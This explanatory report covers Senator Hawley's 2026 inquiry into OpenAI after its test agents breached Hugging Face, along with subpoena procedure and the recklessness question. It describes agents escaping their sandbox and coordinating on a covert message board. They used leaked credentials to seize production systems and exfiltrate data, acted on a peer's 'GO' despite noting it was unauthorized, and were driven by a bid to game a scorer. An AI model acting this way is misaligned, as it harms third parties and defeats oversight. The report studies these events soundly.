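# Senator Josh Hawley's Investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face Breach

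## What happened at Hugging Face and what was public by September 9

On September 9, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally had reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Hawley asked 16 questions, demanded documents and gave the company until October 1 to respond.

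By the time Hawley wrote, Hugging Face had published a notice and then a long technical timeline, and OpenAI had published its own detailed account on August 26. Three outside researchers had also spent six days at OpenAI reviewing what the agents did and wrote. Whether the inquiry was well founded depends a good deal on what those documents had already established.

### The test and the models

An AI agent is an AI model that completes tasks by taking actions on its own, such as running code or using websites. When OpenAI tests an agent, the agent works inside a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) defines as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. The test environment consisted of the sandboxes and a few internal services the agents could reach, and the agents were not supposed to act outside it. In the July tests, the agents had no direct internet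 access and no approved way to communicate with one another, but they shared Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores software packages. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own machines so that agents could install programs without going online.

The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks from outside developers. Each task gives the agent a piece of software with a specified weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the "flag". Before July, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, and some of them may have no solution.

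OpenAI ran these tests with some safeguards switched off. The models that the public uses come with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous hacking activity. With the classifiers on, a low score could mean either that the model cannot hack or that a classifier stopped it from trying. In the technical report published with its August 26 post, OpenAI explains that it wants to know the most a model can do so that it can design safeguards to match before release. Without the classifiers, OpenAI has to rely mostly on the sandbox and the model's own restraint to keep the test away from other people's computers.

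Two models took part in the breach. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product that OpenAI released that same month, though the agents in the test ran it without its usual protections. The other was a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, or IM1. OpenAI did not intend it for the public, and only a small number of its staff used it. IM1 is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

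### July 8 to July 13

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, after agents had knocked Artifactory offline and other warning signs had appeared in May and June. On July 8, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks found that they could leave messages for other agents in the names of folders they created in Artifactory. Agents with separate tasks began using this unauthorized message board to trade files, findings and requests for help. The same day, agents found a way to make Artifactory fetch pages from the internet for them. On July 9, one agent took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running without a password. This gave the agents a computer outside OpenAI to work from.

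The agents turned to Hugging Face because they inferred that the site might hold material about their tasks. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, which work like passwords, in a public dataset. It confirmed that they gave permission to write to the site and posted them on the message board. On July 11, an agent uploaded a doctored dataset. When Hugging Face's servers processed it, they returned internal files, including credentials for the company's production systems, the live machines that serve its users. Later that day, an agent ran commands on those machines. By early July 12, agents had administrator-level access in more than one cluster of servers. OpenAI says they went from the first foothold to this level of access in under 13 hours. They kept copying data and collecting credentials until Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

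OpenAI has released fragments of the agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Some fragments show agents recognizing that they had gone out of bounds. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, added "This is arguably unauthorized", and continued in order to reach a solution. Another stopped over the same problem but resumed after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorization. A few wrote that the activity was unethical and did not take part.

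### How the breach came out

Hugging Face made the breach public on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and said it did not know which model was behind it. It had reported the breach to law enforcement and was still checking whether customer data had been affected. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the intrusion one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

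According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials inside OpenAI, where agents were by then breaking into the company's own research systems, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. They did not connect this activity to Hugging Face until July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. OpenAI called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own evidence. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly the next day. It had learned that its agents broke into Hugging Face a week after Hugging Face removed them, and it might have taken longer without Hugging Face's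 records to compare.

The post that OpenAI (2026) published on July 21 gave few details. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a product close to release. AI executives pressed for more information, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI would publish a technical report after finishing its review. Hugging Face published its timeline on July 27, and a day later OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post. In one of them, OpenAI clarified that the second model was an internal prototype that was never meant for release and that it had since deactivated. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's addition with the Hugging Face report, which ran to 23 pages when Forlini printed it. She put the date on which OpenAI realized that its models were responsible high on her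 list of things still unknown.

OpenAI answered that question, and many others, on August 26 with the blog post and the technical report, together referred to here as OpenAI's August report. Hawley's letter, which followed two weeks later, responds to that report. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". The company identified IM1, dated the first notes between agents to May, and conceded that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. It also described the changes it was making, including stricter isolation of test machines and routine monitoring of chains of thought.

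### What the outside investigators did and counted

A second account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and how they behave, wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI first invited them for two days, from July 29 to July 31. It had them back on August 5 and 6 and again on August 15 and 16, when it supplied fuller data to fill gaps they had pointed out. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information from the text.

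The three investigators' main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), too much for three people to read in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and spot-checked the results. This was awkward because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the breach. METR acknowledges that the AI readers made mistakes and that the team could not rule out deliberate deception by them, although it noticed none.

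Three of their figures have travelled widely:

- About 1,200 agents took part in the message board between July 8 and July 13, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.
- Those agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The first figure is the most reliable. A plain text search for the board's address found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from IM1 and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. As a check, the team looked for the agent behind each of 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that its transcripts covered well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The second figure covers everything on the board, including days of work on other schemes. The share of traffic concerning Hugging Face reached about 60 percent only at the height of the attack, on the afternoon of July 11. The count of 700 is less certain than the other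 two because it depends on what counts as taking part, and some agents may have joined only briefly. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90 percent joined in.

METR attributes about 95 percent of the attacking agents to IM1 and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it cannot rule out a small contribution from another model. According to the technical report, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The breach therefore involved a commercial model as well as a laboratory prototype, although the Sol in these tests lacked the protections of the version on sale.

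METR, the outside team, found that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer they expected to check their work. In July both companies had described agents trying to steal the answers to a test, but METR found that within hours of the first message on the board, agents had worked out from public information how to compute the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it because they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that the scorer would go through their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Many had no legitimate way to pass, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the tasks the specified weakness does not lead to the flag.

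OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had computed, so it did not need the attack to pass. OpenAI gives the same account of the imaginary scorer in its August post, but still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and by early that morning all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but does not know. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face cut off access, and no one knows how far it would have gone otherwise.

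### The harm

The agents got deep into Hugging Face's own systems but, as far as anyone has shown, accessed little that belonged to its users. OpenAI confirms that agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging, and they downloaded four private code repositories. One agent opened a draft change to a private repository. A change like this could have put tampered code into a product, but nobody merged it and it reached no release.

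The best evidence of how the breach affected users is Hugging Face's July 27 timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints its summary. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files point to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a closely related test. The only customer records they read were operational metadata about search queries. Hugging Face later corrected parts of the timeline, including the length of the campaign and the description of the datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company had already reported in its first notice that it saw no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

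This was a small but real loss of confidentiality. The agents took a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account and moved some private material through public Hugging Face repositories, in one case after encrypting it and splitting it into five parts. The 14 credentials they started with also belonged to users, who had presumably exposed them by mistake.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs, most of which failed. Forlini reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, pointed out that every destructive command the agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud systems was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but with the access they had by July 12, they could have chosen to run the commands for real.

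Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials across its systems and bring in forensic specialists, and it advised its users to change their access tokens. Neither its July 16 notice nor OpenAI's August 26 post gives a dollar cost for any of this.

Almost everything known about the damage comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. METR studied how the agents behaved and relied on the companies' timelines for some technical details of the intrusion. The two companies' accounts support each other, and Hugging Face, as the injured party, had no obvious reason to shield OpenAI, though it did have a reason to reassure its own customers.

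## How Hawley opened the investigation and what he could compel

Hawley's letter to Altman is dated Wednesday, September 9. The public learned of it the next day, when Axios broke the story and Hawley's office issued a press release titled "Chairman Hawley Launches Investigation into OpenAI for Hacking, Existential Risk of AI Products".

Hawley opened the inquiry with a letter on Wednesday, September 9, and announced it on Thursday, September 10. The copy of the letter linked in Kapko (2026), *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, has September 9 in its file name, and Reuters gives the same date in a story that Deccan Chronicle reprinted as *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. Kapko's article, published on the trade site CyberScoop, says Hawley wrote on Tuesday, which would be September 8. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026),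 an Associated Press story published by ABC News, dates the launch to Thursday. So does the press release, which opens with the word "Today" and which Targeted News Service lists under September 10.

Hawley opened the investigation with the letter alone. The Senate committee's rules do not require a vote or a hearing before a chair starts an investigation, and Hawley often starts one by writing to a company. In the same week, his office's website reported that he had expanded another investigation, into AI surveillance cameras, by sending letters to the chief executives of Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon.

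### The grounds in the letter

Hawley told Altman that he was acting "in light of new, disturbing evidence", by which, according to Axios, he meant the findings of OpenAI's own internal investigation. He mainly accused OpenAI of being "reckless" for continuing to test after its staff had noticed agents misbehaving. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that the evidence for this charge came from the company's August 26 account, which was already two weeks old. This gave Hawley a firm starting point, since OpenAI could hardly dispute facts it had published.

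Hawley also wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from the August report and had given the METR and Redwood investigators too little to work with, leaving them with "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it.

The investigation was to extend beyond the Hugging Face breach. Hawley wanted the public to know about "other incidents of AI models going rogue". By September, according to Reuters, Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported breaches by their own agents, and OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorized communication. Hawley also said he would look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", meaning the risk that AI kills everyone. This part of the letter had the least connection to the events of July.

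### The extinction warnings

The allegations were a few days old. On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He said he had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He accused them of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post went viral, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied in agreement. He also said that adequate guardrails for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, do not exist, and put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

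Hawley's letter stated that three Anthropic researchers had that week publicly given a greater than 10 percent chance of AI killing all human beings within a decade. Press accounts attribute that figure only to Hubinger, though they show that Coxon was also alarmed. Kapko and the Associated Press quote no percentage from Coxon, and "the end of the decade" was about four years away, not ten. Reuters mentions two researchers, and neither Reuters nor Kapko identifies a third, though a third may well have posted something similar.

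A number like Hubinger's is a personal judgment. He could not have worked it out from past cases, because there are none, and nobody can score it afterwards as they would a weather forecast. It is still reasonable evidence of how worried some well-placed people in the industry are, which is useful to a senator deciding whether Congress should regulate AI at all. It carries some extra weight because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and was describing technology his own employer builds.

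Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction is of very little use in judging what happened at OpenAI in July. Whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests depends on what its staff had seen the agents do in May and June, what damage to other people's computers they could have foreseen, and what OpenAI would have lost by pausing, and the estimate doesn't help with any of those. It seems right that a company whose researchers hold such fears should be more careful than an ordinary software firm, but Hubinger works at a competitor and his estimate was about AI in general.

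If anything, the breach might reasonably raise someone's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. People who fear extinction usually describe AI systems that escape human control and work together toward ends nobody chose, and the breach was a small, well-documented case of agents leaving a closed environment and coordinating. But it does not support any particular number. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and a skeptic who puts the risk at one in a thousand could accept every fact in OpenAI's August report.

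### Why a disaster subcommittee

Hawley wrote as chair of the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, one of three standing subcommittees of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The subcommittee's ranking member, its senior senator from the minority party, was Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. The Census Project's *Revisions to Census Oversight Committees in the 119th Congress* (2025) lists four Republicans and three Democrats on the subcommittee. One of the Democrats, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, sent Altman a separate letter about the agents.

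As its name suggests, much of this subcommittee's work has concerned natural disasters. In May 2025 it held a hearing titled *Examining the Insurance Industry's Claims Practices Following Recent Natural Disasters* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025). A year later Hawley used the chairmanship to press an insurer about tornado damage in his home state. His letter, published as *Hawley Demands State Farm Fulfill Payouts Following Last Year's Devastating Missouri Tornadoes* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026), has much the same form as the one to OpenAI, with accusations followed by numbered questions and a deadline.

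The subcommittee does have some history with technology. It was called the Subcommittee on Threats and Spending Oversight until January 2025, according to The Census Project's *U.S. Senate Organizes Census Committees for the 119th Congress* (2025). In an earlier Congress, its duties included examining how well the government was prepared for emerging threats, including disruptive technologies. Hawley also linked AI to disasters by asking what would happen if AI agents hacked into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities. An attack that shut down a power grid would clearly be a matter for disaster management. The Hugging Face breach was not a disaster in that sense, so it fits the subcommittee's work on disasters only if it is treated as a warning of something worse.

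The subcommittee's legal authority to investigate depends less on its name than on the resolution that funds it. The Senate passed that resolution, Senate Resolution 94, in February 2025, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rules of Procedure* (2025) reprints it. It authorizes the committee, "or any duly authorized subcommittee", to investigate crime and lawlessness affecting national health, welfare and safety, and lists "computer fraud" as an example. It also lets them examine the records and activities of any corporation as part of these investigations. The use of other people's credentials by agents to get into a company's servers is well within that subject, whether or not anyone at OpenAI committed a crime.

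The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, part of the same committee as Hawley's panel, was a more natural choice for the inquiry. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's web page *119th Congress* describes it as the committee's "chief investigative subcommittee". Hawley did not chair it, so the choice of panel reflects which senator took up the case. This had a practical disadvantage, because Hawley's subcommittee lacked the investigations subcommittee's power to have staff take depositions, which are sworn interviews held outside a hearing.

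The Constitution also limits what Congress can compel. The Supreme Court allows Congress to demand information only for a legislative purpose, such as deciding whether a new law is needed, and not simply to expose or punish someone. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court threw out a contempt conviction because a House committee had not made clear what subject it was investigating and how its questions related to that subject. An inquiry into how AI companies contain and monitor their test agents should pass easily, since Congress could write a law on that subject. A demand that rested only on the existential risk of new AI products would be easier to attack as too vague. Hawley's letter included both, which did no harm while he was only asking but would give OpenAI's lawyers an argument if he ever tried to force an answer.

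### What a voluntary answer exposes OpenAI to

By itself, Hawley's letter was a voluntary request, though his wording and the headlines made it sound like an order. Altman could have ignored it and let the October 1 deadline pass without breaking the law or facing a penalty.

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, even when not under oath. A false statement is material if it could influence the government's decision. The statute applies more narrowly to Congress than to government agencies, but it covers "any investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee or subcommittee in keeping with the chamber's rules. Hawley wrote as chairman and described the inquiry as an investigation in that role, which matters because a false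 reply to a senator writing purely on his own behalf might fall outside the statute.

Prosecutors used this law against Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, who pleaded guilty in 2018 to making false statements to Congress in a letter to the House and Senate intelligence committees about a Trump real estate project in Moscow.

Section 1505 makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a congressional inquiry or try to do so, with the same five-year maximum sentence. Obstruction can include misleading a committee or altering, hiding or destroying documents. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Mitchell* (1989) that the law can protect a congressional investigation before a committee has formally authorized it. OpenAI would therefore have taken a serious risk if it had deleted message board logs or internal chats after September 9 to keep them from Hawley.

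Neither law makes it a crime to decline to answer a senator's questions. OpenAI could answer only some of them, or none, as long as what it did say was true and not deliberately misleading. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the appeals court in Washington overturned convictions for concealing facts because the defendant had no legal duty to volunteer them. Hawley would have needed a subpoena, not just a letter, to force OpenAI to hand over documents it wanted to withhold.

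### How Hawley could have issued a subpoena

A subpoena is a formal order to testify or hand over documents. Hawley could not issue one entirely on his own. The procedure is in the subcommittee's own rules, adopted in February 2025 and published as Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rules of Procedure* (2025):

1. Hawley notifies Kim of the subpoena he wants. Kim can approve it, or he can object within two days, not counting weekends and some holidays. If Kim says nothing, Hawley may go ahead.
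2. If Kim objects, Hawley can put the subpoena to a vote of the subcommittee.
3. Once he has authority from Kim, from Kim's silence or from a vote, Hawley gives written notice to the leaders of the full committee, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Gary Peters of Michigan. They get two working days' warning but no veto. They can waive the wait, and Hawley can skip it by certifying that the subpoena is urgent.
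4. Hawley, or another member he designates, signs it.

This takes about four working days if everyone uses the full time allowed. Hawley could do it in an afternoon with Kim's agreement and a certificate of urgency.

The arrangement is ordinary for the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* finds that most Senate committees have the chair authorize subpoenas with the ranking member's agreement, while most House committees leave the decision to the chair. Kim could not have blocked a subpoena alone, because the four Republicans could outvote the three Democrats, but it would have failed if they lost one Republican vote.

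Three Democrats acting together could have blocked a vote by staying away. The subcommittee cannot do routine business unless at least one minority member is present, and the full committee's rules let any member insist on a meeting if the chair would rather poll senators individually. The Democrats seem to have had little reason to stay away, since Blumenthal was pressing OpenAI with questions of his own.

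Hawley's powers had two other limits. The subcommittee's rule refers to producing documents "at a hearing", so he would probably have had to schedule a hearing to go with a document subpoena. That would have been easy, since a single senator is enough to take sworn testimony. His staff also could not have taken depositions, because Senate Resolution 94 gives that power only to staff of the full committee and the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Investigators usually find out who knew what and when by questioning people individually, in private and under oath. Hawley's staff could have asked OpenAI's engineers for voluntary interviews instead.

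As chair of the full committee, Paul has a simpler way to subpoena documents or witnesses. He must notify Peters and wait 72 hours, excluding weekends, but he does not need Peters to agree. Hawley could have asked Paul to issue subpoenas for him, including for depositions.

OpenAI would presumably have objected that some of the material was commercially sensitive or would help hackers. Congress does not have to accept either as a reason for withholding documents. But the committee's rules allow senators to close a hearing to protect trade secrets a company supplied in confidence, if publishing them would unduly damage its competitive position. Hawley could have used this rule to see the details redacted from the August report without making them public.

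### What happens to a company that defies a subpoena

If OpenAI had refused to produce documents even under a subpoena, Hawley would have needed many more senators to support enforcing it, and then either a prosecutor or a judge to act.

Criminal contempt of Congress is a misdemeanor that carries one to twelve months in jail and a fine. It covers willfully ignoring a subpoena or refusing to answer a question "pertinent to the question under inquiry", and a vague mandate about existential risk could make pertinence harder to prove. The full committee would ordinarily report the contempt to the Senate. If the Senate voted for it, the presiding officer would certify the case to the US attorney in Washington. The statute requires the US attorney to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department decides for itself whether to prosecute. After referrals from the House, it charged former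 Trump adviser Steve Bannon in 2021 but declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, in 2022. In September 2024, the Senate voted to hold Ralph de la Torre, chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care, in criminal contempt for skipping a hearing, its first such vote in more than fifty years.

A conviction punishes the witness without necessarily getting the documents, so a civil suit would have been more useful to Hawley. A 1978 law allows the Senate to ask the federal district court in Washington to order compliance with a subpoena. Anyone who disobeys the order is in contempt of court and can be fined or jailed until they comply. The law excludes most disputes with federal officials but applies to private companies. Before the Senate can sue, the full committee has to report a resolution by majority vote and the Senate has to pass it. The committee had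 eight Republicans and seven Democrats when it printed its rules in March 2025, so Hawley would again have needed every Republican vote or some Democratic support.

The best precedent for enforcing a subpoena comes from the same committee. In October 2015, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified advertising site Backpage, for documents on how the company screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Ferrer refused, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to take him to court. Even with that unanimous support, a judge did not order him to comply until August, ten months after the subpoena.

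At the same ten-month pace, a subpoena sent the day after Hawley's October 1 deadline would have led to a court order in August 2027. Democrats won the Senate in November and were due to take over its committees long before then. A subpoena can remain in force after a Congress ends, and Senate Resolution 94 extended subpoenas authorized under its predecessor, but the next committee chair decides whether to pursue it. If OpenAI wanted to resist, it could expect to hold out until Hawley's chairmanship ended. After that, the investigation would depend on whether Democrats on the committee were willing to continue it.

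## Was it reckless to keep testing?

Hawley's main charge is that OpenAI was "reckless", but press accounts of his letter differ slightly on what he considered reckless. In the Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, it was OpenAI's decision to continue testing after it had detected rogue behavior. Axios describes the complaint as a failure to take "more drastic action" once researchers knew their agents had gone rogue. Kapko applies the word to the conduct of OpenAI's leaders before the breach.

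These versions put different people at fault. Reuters' version concerns the decisions to let a test run on in late June and to restart the tests in July. Axios' version is broader and would also cover half-measures, such as repairing a server instead of withdrawing the model. Kapko's is the hardest to prove, because OpenAI maintains that some of its leaders didn't know an important fact. In all three, people at OpenAI knew that agents were going out of bounds, and the company carried on.

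### The warning signs from May to July

Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report. The dates below are from its text and closing table of events, with times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, the first post on the message board | No known reaction |
| May 26 | Agents made Artifactory fetch pages from the internet | "Around the same time", a team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
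| June 26 | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory and created their own accounts | No known reaction |
| June 27 | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network for ways into other machines | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic knocked Artifactory offline | Responders found the administrator-level takeover and shut the server down |
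| July 6 | Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed | OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online |
| July 7 | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet at 00:06 and started a new message board at 16:01 | No known reaction |
| July 19 | Agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

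The Next Web dates the restart to July 8, which is a day late. The mistake probably comes from the timeline in OpenAI's August 26 post, which lists the rebuilt server under July 8, although the technical report has it online at 01:16 on July 6. The correct date makes the repair look a little better, because it held for nearly two days, but it makes the restart look worse, because the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. It was still the afternoon of July 7 in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, when they got back on.

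OpenAI's own table has a smaller inconsistency. It lists both May 26 and June 4 as the first time agents used Artifactory to reach "arbitrary" outside addresses. Hawley's charge doesn't depend on which date is right, since the technical report makes clear that by May 26 agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have.

A team at OpenAI had seen the message board by about May 26, so for roughly 54 of the 68 days between the first note on May 12 and the alert on July 19, somebody at the company knew that agents were using it and getting online. The Next Web rounds the 68 days to two months between the first sign and detection, which makes it sound as if OpenAI noticed nothing the whole time. The restart came 42 days after the team's sighting and 10 days after the June 27 alert. On July 11, two weeks after that alert, an agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

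Greg Casar (2026), a House Democrat from Texas, made a similar point in a letter to Altman on September 2. He wrote that OpenAI's systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that evaluations continued in each case. They did continue after June 27, but after July 5 they stopped for about two days. OpenAI does not say whether someone ordered the break or the tests couldn't run without Artifactory.

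### Recklessness and negligence

The usual American reference for the word "reckless" is the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in their situation. A person is negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't, and that failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

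Suppose two drivers with equally worn brakes each hit a pedestrian and cause the same injuries. One drove despite a mechanic's warning that the brakes were about to fail, while the other hadn't had the brakes checked in years. The first driver was reckless, and the second was at most negligent.

Civil courts define negligence and recklessness more loosely. Negligence in an ordinary lawsuit requires only a lack of reasonable care, not a gross deviation from it. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court noted that civil law generally also considers someone reckless if they ignore a high risk so obvious that they should have known about it. The Court added that a jury may infer that a person knew about a risk from the fact that it was obvious.

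Hawley was making a political accusation, so he did not need to meet any of these standards. But the Code's test is useful for checking whether he chose the right word. House members had already asked OpenAI about the lesser fault, "potential negligence", in an August letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar.

Continuing to test was reckless in the strict sense only if OpenAI's staff saw the behavior, understood the risk, and resumed testing without an adequate fix when they could have taken a reasonable precaution. A charge of negligence requires most of the same facts, but not that anyone understood the risk.

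### What the staff saw

OpenAI concedes that its staff saw agents misbehaving, and they saw more each time. In May, a team saw one agent using the message board and some unauthorized internet access. On June 27, responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and as a staging point for reaching other machines. On July 5, they found an account that agents had created for themselves, unauthorized storage areas, and plug-ins that could run commands on the server.

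Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened its account of the missed signals with the June 27 decision, which looks like the worst of them. In May the team may have seen only fragments of evidence. On June 27 the responders had a correct diagnosis while the test was still running, but they advised letting it continue. They don't appear to have found the administrator access that agents had gained the day before.

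It's less clear that the people running the tests knew. Axios writes that researchers became aware, but in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) interprets the technical report as showing that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers conducting the evaluation. OpenAI identifies those who saw the activity in May only as "an internal team" and those who saw it in June only as "on-call response staff." The June responders may well have been security engineers who had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested its models.

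### Whether anyone understood the risk

The strict charge of recklessness requires that someone who let the tests continue was aware that agents might get out of the test environment and damage somebody else's systems. The charge depends mostly on this point.

In its August 26 post, OpenAI answers that the broader implications of the message board and the internet access were "not yet understood" in early July, and that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or how significant it was. If this is true, those leaders did not consciously disregard the danger of agents working together. But it does not rebut a charge of negligence, because negligence is a failure to understand what one should have.

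The answer also covers only the leaders "responsible for incident detection and response", not those who oversaw the research model or the evaluations. And it concerns only the board and the internet access. The July 5 responders had found that agents had taken over Artifactory, a server that the agents could reach from inside the test environment and that had its own internet connection. That was alarming enough for someone who knew nothing of the board or the internet access to worry about where the agents would go next.

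OpenAI had certainly thought about escapes in general. The technical report lists uncontrolled outbound network activity and contact with prohibited destinations among the risks its controls were meant to address. There is also some evidence of more specific warnings. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on August 4 that it had been "on notice of the risks", citing a report of an agent that left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Blumenthal's (2026) letter to Altman quotes an OpenAI staffer who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

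The staffer's remark might mean that people at OpenAI knew what their agents could do and accepted the danger, but it might equally mean that they had seen so many agents probing their sandboxes that one more didn't stand out. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, as a constant problem in training. Staff who saw it every week and had never seen it hurt an outsider could easily have taken the message board for another case of it. That would be a bad mistake, but closer to negligence than to recklessness.

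OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a blog post that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real-world hacking, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. If so, OpenAI is less likely to have consciously disregarded the risk. But by July 5 it had new evidence of those skills, because the agents had taken over Artifactory through a previously unknown flaw.

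On May 26, agents in a separate research project found the credentials of six Hugging Face users, which had been exposed online. The agents used them to create a repository on the site and set up a relay there for reaching other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. But it happened around the time the internal team noticed "instances of disallowed internet access", and OpenAI does not say which instances the team saw. If this was one of them, then about six weeks before the breach, people at OpenAI knew that its agents would use strangers' credentials on Hugging Face's own site. That would make it much harder to accept that nobody saw the risk to outsiders.

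It is also unclear whose state of mind counts. The June 27 responders knew about the message board but apparently not about the administrator access, and OpenAI says the leaders who knew about that access in July did not know about the message board. Perhaps no single person knew both facts when testing resumed. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what a bank's employees separately knew, but other courts have looked for at least one person with the guilty state of mind. Under the Model Penal Code, a company's liability generally depends on whether the board of directors or a senior manager authorized or "recklessly tolerated" the offense, and an on-call engineer would not usually count as a senior manager.

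The public evidence supports negligence fairly strongly and recklessness only weakly. OpenAI has come close to conceding negligence. It wrote in its August 26 post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which implies that the company fell short of a standard. The technical report published the same day uses "could have" instead.

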